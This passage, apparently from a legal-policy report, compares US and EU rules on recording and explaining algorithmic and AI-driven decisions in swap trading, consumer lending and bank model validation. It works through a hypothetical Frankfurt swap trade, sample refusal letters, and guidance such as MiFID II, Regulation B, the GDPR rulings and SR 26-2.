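Under Article 16 of MiFID II, an investment firm must keep records of its services and transactions that are sufficient for its national authority to supervise it. A supplementing regulation, 2017/565, requires in terms close to the American ones that the authority be able to reconstitute each key stage in the processing of each transaction. The authority must also be able to see easily any correction and what the record contained before it. Article 16 separately requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about trades and keep them for five years, or seven if the authority asks. MiFIR, the EU regulation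 adopted with MiFID II, requires firms to keep data on orders and transactions for five years. The American period is much longer for a ten-year swap but much shorter for telephone calls.

Article 17 regulates the algorithm as well as the trade, unlike the CFTC's swap records rules. It covers any firm whose software decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. ESMA interprets this broadly, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. The Frankfurt algorithm clearly qualifies, so the bank must notify its regulator that it trades this way. The regulator can then ask for a description of the bank's strategies, the limits on its algorithms, its main controls and the details of its tests, and the bank must keep records on all of these.

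*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out what a firm must do in practice. Before the Frankfurt bank first used its algorithm, it needed a documented method for developing and testing it, a test environment separate from live trading, and approval from a person designated by senior management. The tests had to show that the algorithm would not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, including under stress. The bank also had to set limits in advance, for example on the number and size of its orders.

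Article 5 requires a designated person to review every later material change to the software before it goes live. The firm must record when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. These records give a supervisor a history of the software but not a copy of it, and Article 5 does not require the firm to keep old versions in working order.

Once a year the firm must assess and validate its systems, algorithms and controls, which includes testing whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, publishes a template for the assessment that follows the regulation article by article.

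The regulation also requires the firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The Frankfurt bank could use the kill function to stop the remaining €90 million of its programme, but not to undo the swap with the New York bank, which became binding when the algorithm accepted the quote.

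Article 13 requires automated surveillance for market manipulation, and the surveillance system must be able to replay order and transaction data after the event. The firm replays the stored sequence of orders and trades without rerunning the model that chose the orders.

### The order, field by field

The Frankfurt bank must report the trade to its national authority by the end of the next working day, 2 December. The EU's standard for transaction reports, Delegated Regulation 2017/590, has 65 fields. Most describe the instrument, the parties, the price and the time. One field holds a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, in this case the trader who wanted to pay a fixed rate on €100 million. Another holds a code for the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade, in this case the algorithm. If a person and an algorithm share the execution, the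 firm uses criteria it set beforehand to decide which was mainly responsible.

The trading venue keeps its own order records under Delegated Regulation 2017/580, with similar codes, so a supervisor can compare them with the firm's records. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep order records in a prescribed format. The Frankfurt bank sends a handful of requests in a morning, so it would keep its records under the general rules.

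These comparisons work only if all the clocks involved are synchronized. The EU's 2017 clock standard required firms' clocks to stay within one millisecond of UTC for most electronic trading and within 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading. Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 replaced that standard in 2025 and extended the duty to more kinds of firms. The fields in transaction reports may also change, since ESMA asked the industry in June 2025 how to simplify reporting.

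| Question about the order | CFTC swap rules | MiFID II and related EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bank trade? | All terms of the swap, product name, transaction identifier | Instrument, quantity and currency |
| At what price? | 2.73%, plus fees | 2.73% |
| When? | To the nearest minute | To the millisecond for most electronic trading |
| With whom? | Name and identifier of the New York bank | Identifiers of buyer and seller |
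| Which other quotes did it receive? | All three, each with its time | Quotes in the venue's records and the bank's own |
| Who decided to trade? | No dedicated field, but the order and messages may show it | Code for the trader |
| Which algorithm executed the order? | No dedicated field | Code for the algorithm |
| Why did it trade at 10:32? | No field | No field |

The two regimes differ most on whether the algorithm must be identified. The EU transaction report must name the software that placed the order, but the CFTC's list for a swap does not require the bank to do this.

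Even the European code may not fully identify an algorithm that contains a trained model. The reporting standard requires the code to be unique to a set of computer code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently for an algorithm or a version of one. Those definitions suit a program that changes only when a programmer edits it. Suppose the Frankfurt bank retrains its model every month on recent prices. The program and the strategy stay the same, but the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, change. It is unclear whether the bank then needs a new code. If it keeps the old one, the transaction report identifies the algorithm but not which month's model made the prediction. The record of material changes would include that information only if the bank treats each retraining as material.

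### The missing reason

So the file can show that the algorithm took the best of three quotes, and it can partly explain the timing. The trader's instruction to finish by noon, which the bank should have kept with the order, explains why the algorithm could not wait all day. A supervisor could learn from the description of the strategy that the algorithm trades sooner when it predicts that rates will rise, but neither record shows what it predicted at 10:32.

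If the bank stored the prediction, it may show simply that the model forecast a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point over the next ten minutes and the algorithm traded ahead of it. The forecast was wrong, but a wrong forecast breaks no rule. If the bank didn't store the prediction, it could run the same version of the model on that morning's market data, assuming it kept both. Without either the prediction or a working replay, the bank can only guess, so the engineers have a good practical argument here. But because the algorithm's own requests affect the market, neither a replay nor any stored data can show what the three dealers would have quoted if it had asked them for €20 million or approached them after someone else.

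The trading rules leave this out partly because supervisors can do a lot without it. Under the EU's rules on market manipulation, an order that gives other traders a misleading signal can be unlawful whatever led the algorithm to send it. When a firm trades for a client, Article 27 of MiFID II requires it to take sufficient steps to get the best possible result and to be able to show that it followed its execution policy. The firm can do this by comparing its prices and costs with what was available on other venues at the time. The Frankfurt bank was trading for itself, so it doesn't have to give anyone that explanation for this order.

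### ESMA's briefing on AI

In a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading published on 26 February, ESMA (2026) came closer to asking firms for the reasons behind their algorithms' decisions. The briefing is for national authorities, whose practices had diverged on controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and it includes a section on AI. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that neither MiFID II nor Delegated Regulation 2017/589 specifically addresses AI, and that algorithmic trading that uses AI does not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A firm should still be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

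How much explanation this calls for is open to interpretation. The Frankfurt bank could explain in general that its model forecasts rates and that the forecasts influence the timing of orders, but it could not explain a particular order unless it had also kept the forecast. ESMA does not ask for identical output from repeated runs.

The briefing may have more effect on how firms handle retraining. Linklaters notes that a series of small changes can together amount to a material one, which fairly describes a model retrained every month. The law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says firms should timestamp, approve and record material changes. A bank that followed this advice would eventually have to stop treating each new set of weights as routine, and its records would then make it easier to work out which model was live on 1 December.

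The briefing is not binding. CMS notes that it has no "comply or explain" mechanism, which would require those who depart from it to give reasons, but recommends treating it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The underlying rules make firms fully responsible for algorithms they outsource, though some summaries attribute this requirement to the briefing. RegAlert (2026), a regulatory news service, writes that the briefing "mandates" it.

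### CFTC advisory 24-17

Four divisions of the CFTC wrote staff advisory 24-17, the agency's main document on AI, to remind firms that existing law still applies when they use AI. The advisory, issued on 5 December 2024, states that it creates no new binding rules and represents only the views of those divisions, which may not be the Commission's (CFTC, 2024). Khatchadourian and Franco, the two IBM employees, present it as a duty to "document all AI outcomes", but it contains no such duty.

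The advisory consists mostly of examples. An exchange that uses AI to detect abusive trading still needs enough compliance staff. A swap dealer that uses AI to help collect initial margin must still confirm that the system performs adequately. A fund operator that uses generative AI to update a disclosure document remains responsible for its contents. The passage on recordkeeping is just as general and does not mention storing a model's outputs. The Frankfurt bank must record the trade because it is a swap, and would have to do so even if a trader had agreed it by telephone.

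The advisory appears to still be in force. CFTC staff usually withdraw such documents by public notice, as they did in March 2025 with an advisory on clearing digital assets (CFTC, 2025) and in February 2026 with advisory 25-36 (CFTC, 2026). No such notice seems to exist for 24-17. The advisory takes its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the revocation did not affect the obligations the advisory lists, because they come from the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations.

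New rules may follow. The CFTC held a public forum on 28 October 2026 whose agenda covered, among other topics, which CFTC requirements might apply when an AI agent trades on someone's behalf. The agenda contained no regulatory decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to agents in finance at the forum and asked the industry for its views.

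### What regulators have punished

The largest penalties for poor trading records have had little to do with models. In September 2022 the CFTC ordered 11 financial institutions to pay more than $710 million because their staff had discussed business on unapproved channels such as WhatsApp and the firms had not kept the messages.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that many employees of Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades largely by algorithm, could change important settings of its live models without approval. Staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, so the firm made trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the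 findings.

That September the SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly made the models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, told the firm that their forecasts were unique, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

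Neither Dodd-Frank's swap rules nor MiFID II was the basis for these cases. The order against the firm relied mainly on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and the complaint against Wu relies on the general prohibitions of securities fraud. (The order also penalised Two Sigma under a whistleblower rule that does derive from Dodd-Frank, because the firm had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with the authorities.)

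The SEC did not accuse Two Sigma of using models that gave different results on different runs. An altered model could have been deterministic and produced the same copied forecast every time. A replay would have exposed the change only if someone had run the approved settings and compared the result with the live forecasts. Restricting who could change the settings would have prevented the problem more directly, and a log of every change and who approved it would have made the problem much easier to find.

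## Lending: the reasons a refused borrower must be given

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. This is the strictest US duty to explain a credit decision. Congress added it in 1976 because it expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants could correct mistakes or improve their chances next time.

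### The adverse action notice

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to give an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must be in writing, and must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. An applicant who asks within 60 days must get the reasons within 30 days of the request. Companies with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can explain its refusals orally.

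The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Writing that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the required score is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot leave out a principal factor, even if it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must include it. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

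The reasons must be accurate, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating whether the applicant had lived there for too short a time. A pattern that a validator of capital models might reject as counterintuitive is acceptable in a notice, provided the lender discloses the factor.

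When lenders combine a model with human judgement, as many do, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a model passes an application and a loan officer then refuses it because of an unstable work history, software that automatically prints the model's lowest-scoring factors would produce a false notice. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

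The Act is therefore a strict mandate, as Zhou and colleagues call it, but only for giving reasons. Neither the Act nor Regulation B mentions repeated runs of a model.

### What Dodd-Frank added

The CFPB took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve, except for rules covering certain car dealers, and reissued it in December 2011 with almost no change of substance. According to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), Dodd-Frank extended the time applicants have to sue from two years to five. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used and the notice for only 25 months. A lender could therefore lawfully discard a file almost three years before the applicant loses the right to sue over it.

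Section 1100F of Dodd-Frank amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act. When a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit report and uses a credit score in doing so, it must disclose the score and the range of possible scores. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them, according to a Federal Reserve rule in the Federal Register (2011). These factors explain the score, but Regulation B requires reasons for the lender's decision, and the commentary states that listing the key factors does not meet that requirement.

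Section 1473 regulates models directly. It covers automated valuation models, which estimate what a home is worth from data such as recent sales nearby. Six federal agencies adopted the final rule in 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. Mortgage lenders and firms that turn mortgages into securities must have controls over the models they use to value a borrower's main home as collateral. The controls must:

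- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of the data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law.

The agencies added the last item under a clause that allowed them to include other factors. They let each firm design controls suited to its size and risks. A lender might test samples by comparing estimates with later sale prices, which would show whether the model is accurate but not whether it returns the same value when run twice on the same inputs.

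### Two circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders cannot use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so, and failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau warns that tools which explain a model afterwards only approximate it. Lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

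Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believes the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

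The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on firms. It also planned to reduce enforcement and give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from the withdrawn documents. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but it does not appear to have reissued either circular.

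The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation*, an article for practitioners, that the bureau did not dispute the content of anything it withdrew. The group also argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). It has an interest in that conclusion, but the duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, which were only guidance. The duty comes from the Act, the regulation and the official commentary, all of which survive. Other federal agencies, state attorneys general and applicants can still enforce it.

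Lenders have more room to argue about explanation tools, however. The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which is easy with a scorecard. In a model of 400 boosted trees, no factor has a score of its own until a tool assigns one. A lender could argue that a widely used tool is close enough. An applicant could reply that an unchecked approximation can't be relied on to describe the factors actually scored. The applicant's reading seems better, but the bureau no longer officially supports it.

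### The changes of 2026 and the role of the states

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B in three areas but did not change the duty to give reasons. The main change concerns disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not prohibit such policies unless a lender intentionally uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

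Two organisations sued on 29 October to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which helps represent them. If the rule survives, accurate notices may matter more to applicants who suspect discrimination, because the new text requires them to show intent and the stated reason may be one of their few pieces of evidence.

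A second rule, issued on 1 May, removed the reasons for refusals from the small-business loan data that lenders must report under section 1071 of Dodd-Frank, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A refused business can still get its reasons, but the bureau won't be able to use this data to compare reasons across lenders.

Some states are moving the other way. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data could help an applicant more than a Regulation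 B notice does if a figure is wrong, but it would help less if the figures are right and the applicant wants to know which ones affected the decision.

Massachusetts has relied on existing laws. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model for refinancing loans used the average default rate at the applicant's former college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. Campbell also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices did not always give accurate reasons. The company agreed to set up an AI governance system, test its models and report to the attorney general. Because the parties settled, no court ruled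 on the allegations.

A standard checklist can hide a factor such as the college default rate, which describes how other people repaid their loans. If that rate was a principal reason for a refusal, a notice citing the applicant's "credit history" would be false, whatever that history was. The disparate-impact allegation would be harder to bring under Regulation B from July 2026 onward, but Massachusetts also relied on its own consumer protection law.

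### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have turned these provisions into fairly concrete duties.

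The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (case C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply to the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a bureau could avoid the duty because it took no decision, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

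In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

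The Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026 through national laws. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, disclose that it assessed the application automatically. The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

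The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Lenders that use them will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and keep the logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires a system's accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout its life. A system can maintain its accuracy without repeating every output exactly, so this article offers only limited support for requiring reproducibility.

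These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Article 86 will also entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already provides one. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already entitle most refused borrowers to such an explanation.

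### One refusal, two letters

Suppose someone applies for a personal loan of 15,000 dollars or euros on 1 December 2026. The lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 600. The applicant scores 560, and the system refuses the loan without human involvement.

| Fact about the applicant | Points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debt payments take 46% of income | 70 | 118 | 125 |
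| Seven overdrafts in the past year | 65 | 105 | 122 |
| Eight months in current job | 95 | 110 | 133 |
| Good credit-bureau score | 180 | 150 | 155 |
| Savings worth four months' pay | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| **Total** | **560** | **608** | **655** |

The first method in the Regulation B commentary compares the applicant with people who barely passed. The applicant's largest shortfalls are then debt payments (48 points), overdrafts (40) and time in the job (15). The second method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and the largest shortfalls become overdrafts (57), debt payments (55) and time in the job (38). A lender using the first method might reasonably leave out time in the job, but a lender using the second would find that harder to defend. Regulation B allows both methods, so the reasons given can vary somewhat even when the score is the same.

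A US lender can combine the notices under the two statutes, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. A cautious one might write:

> December 15, 2026
>
> We cannot approve your application of December 1 for a loan of $15,000. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - debt payments too high for your income
> - number of overdrafts in the past 12 months
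> - short time in your current job.
>
> We also used a credit score from [name, address and telephone number of the credit bureau]. Your score on December 1 was 712, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were a short credit history and a small number of accounts. The bureau did not make our decision and cannot explain it. You can ask it for a free copy of your report within 60 days, and you can dispute anything that is wrong or incomplete.
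>
> [Name and address of the lender; the standard statement on credit discrimination; name and address of the federal agency responsible.]

The two lists share no items. An applicant who read only the key factors might spend a year building a credit history when the overdrafts were the bigger problem.

In the EU, the lender would first send a short refusal that mentions the automated assessment and the right to a human review. If the applicant asked for an explanation, the lender might reply:

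> Our system refused your application for a loan of €15,000 automatically. It gives points for five facts about each applicant and approves applications that reach 600 points. Yours received 560.
>
> Your debt payments, your overdrafts and the short time in your current job lowered the result. Your credit-bureau score and your savings raised it. If your debt payments had taken less than 35% of your income instead of 46%, you would have received 605 points and we would have approved the loan. The same is true if you had gone overdrawn no more than twice in the past year instead of seven times.
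>
> An automated assessment can rely on outdated information or miss something important, such as a recent pay rise. You can send us your comments and ask a member of staff to review both the assessment and our decision. [Name of the credit bureau, the result of our enquiry, the types of data used, and how to contest the decision.]

The applicant learns much more from the European letter about what to change. An EU lender might object that the pass mark and points are trade secrets. It could probably leave out some of the numbers as long as the applicant could still understand how the system used the data, but an authority or court would make the final decision.

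Neither duty requires the lender to run the model again on the original application. The US notice has to describe the decision the lender made, so the lender needs the facts and points from that day. If the lender waits for the applicant to ask, the reasons may not be due until four months after the application. If it has retrained its model by then, running the new version would produce reasons for a decision the lender never made. The lender can avoid this by calculating and storing the reasons when it refuses the application.

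The European explanation may require running the model again, because the lender has to find out what the decision would have been with lower debt payments or fewer overdrafts. An employee can work this out on paper for a scorecard, but a 400-tree model has to be rerun with the altered data. Applicants may ask months later, so the lender should either keep the version that made the decision in working order or calculate some alternatives in advance. The Court said this kind of explanation could be enough, so a lender may be able to explain its decision in another way. A human review doesn't require rerunning the model, since the reviewer can consider new information and reach a different decision.

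Random variation causes a harder problem. Suppose a lender's model refused the same applicant on every run but gave debt payments as the reason half the time and overdrafts the other half. The lender could truthfully report the reasons from the run that produced the refusal, but the applicant could object that a reason that disappears on the next run was not a principal one. Regulation B has no test for settling this dispute because its drafters had scorecards and loan officers in mind.

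## Model validation: what supervisors expect and how far it binds

Before a bank uses a model to refuse anyone, its validators should check whether the model gives consistent reasons for its decisions. Validators assess whether a model is sound, and they should be independent enough to challenge the people who built it. Zhou and colleagues at Amazon cite the US guidance on model validation, SR 11-7, as a strict mandate, and many other technical papers do much the same. But SR 11-7 never had the force of law, and on 17 April 2026 the agencies behind it replaced it with looser guidance.

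### What SR 11-7 expected

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced SR 11-7's replacement.

The agencies worried that a model might be wrong, or that staff might use a good model for a job it didn't suit. Their remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, gain nothing from its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. They divided validation into an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of its output with actual outcomes. They also expected banks to keep an inventory of models, review each one at least once a year, and log every change to the code.

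The passage on documentation comes closest to what engineers mean by reproducibility. Someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to learn from the documents how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. That would help an examiner reviewing an old loan file, as would the log of code changes, which shows which version was running. But a bank could meet both expectations and still be unable to reproduce its old scores.

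### The validation cycle under SR 26-2

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps the main parts of the cycle but leaves much more to the bank. Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets uses a model of 400 boosted trees to predict defaults on personal loans. The bank would first decide how material the model is, based on its purpose and how much business relies on it. This model affects a large portfolio, so it deserves rigorous validation. If the bank also has a model that forecasts queues in its branches, it may decide only to list and monitor that model.

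The validators then look at conceptual soundness: the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. With a traditional model they could ask whether the theory made sense, but no theory explains why the 217th tree splits applicants at 31% of income. For tree models like this one, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theoretical construction. These are alternatives, so the bank could choose just to compare the trees with a scorecard on the same borrowers, and SR 26-2 would not require the validators to explain any individual score.

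Outcomes analysis comes next. Say the model gave the 20,000 borrowers of 2025 an average PD of 3%, which implies 600 defaults, and 780 of them defaulted. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{20{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 24$$

The extra 180 defaults then put the total more than seven standard deviations above the forecast, too many to explain by chance. A recession could still explain them, because it hits many borrowers at once and the independence assumption fails. The validators would therefore also check how the model ranked applicants. If those with the worst scores still defaulted most often, the bank can probably raise all the estimates and keep the trees. If not, it needs a new model.

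Monitoring is meant to catch problems before a model's forecasts can be tested. A one-year default forecast takes a year to test, but the bank can see within weeks that a new phone app is bringing in younger applicants with short credit histories. Under SR 26-2, banks should watch for such changes in clients, products, data and markets. The guidance sets no timetable for revalidation. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

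The guidance on documentation has shrunk the most. The agencies now write only that adequate documentation "helps to support" model risk management, for instance by keeping operations going and tracking recommendations. They have dropped SR 11-7's expectation that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it from its documentation. For someone who has to check a 2026 decision in 2030, that was the most useful part of SR 11-7.

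The validation cycle does not require validators to rerun old applications. They compare the model with outcomes, with other models and with their own expectations. A model with some randomness in its scores can therefore pass if the errors average out over 20,000 loans, even though a random error may be the reason an applicant just below the cut-off was rejected.

Validators still have a practical reason to care about repeatability. If the trees beat the scorecard by half a percentage point on an accuracy measure, and retraining them with a new seed changes the result by more than that, validators can't tell from the benchmark which model is better.

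### No "enforceable standards"

SR 26-2 is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies generally leave smaller banks out, unless they rely heavily on complex models or do business that community banks traditionally avoid. (In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation.)

Even for the large banks, the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and the agencies promise that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. That goes further than the general principle that guidance is not law. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could tell a bank that its validation fell short of the guidance, but examiners now need another ground for criticism.

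Under two exceptions in a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who visits the bank with 780 defaults could therefore object that it is endangering itself by pricing loans far too low, or that its refusal notices give false reasons, which would violate Regulation B. The examiner could not object merely because nobody benchmarked the trees.

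On 27 August 2026 the OCC announced a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that examiners expect a bank to fix. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC's revised enforcement policy is meant to focus on problems that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance. The policy also lets the agency escalate enforcement against a large or complex bank over practices it would treat more leniently at a community bank.

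Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap the higher bar for examiners' criticism because it could obstruct oversight of AI risks. That worry seems justified for validation in particular, because validation is meant to find a model's faults before they cause losses, when it is hard to prove that a fault is material. The case for the new policy is that examiners can take up much of a bank's time with paperwork for models that would never have hurt anyone, and both concerns could apply to the same bank.

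When the OCC issued the new guidance in April 2026, it withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and the "Model Risk Management" booklet of its examiners' handbook. The booklet, last revised in 2021, was the most explicit US text on explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether the model's level of explainability suited its use. SR 26-2 contains no equivalent requirement.

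### Models from vendors

Many banks buy models from vendors that may not disclose the code, training data or method. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but still applies its principles to these models. A bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate it, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the adjustments.

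A bank can hardly understand development data it has never received. SR 11-7 was more explicit about this gap, warning that banks might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest position among the authorities that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. It considers a third party's model unfit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. Applied literally, that would rule out much current practice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

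US guidance on vendors may change again. On 11 September 2026 the banking agencies asked for comments on proposed guidance about third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

### What applies to generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents in a footnote, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other AI, such as boosted trees and fraud-detection networks. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A rule that refuses anyone with seven overdrafts is therefore not a model, but a scorecard whose points come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers presumably is, even though calculating a score takes only simple arithmetic.

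The boundary is hard to apply to systems that combine several techniques. If an agent gathers an applicant's documents, runs the 400 trees and drafts a recommendation, the natural reading is that SR 26-2 covers the trees but not the agent. Yet the agent might make the error, for instance by copying last year's income into the application, and the validators could approve the trees without ever seeing it.

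Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls on excluded systems. Binding law still applies to them. A lender that denies someone credit on an AI agent's advice must still give accurate reasons, and a bank that lets an agent make reckless payments is still engaging in an unsafe practice.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything the agency used to call artificial intelligence. Examiners may use the framework to judge systems used in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Its main idea is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however advanced the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model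 that only drafts internal documents.

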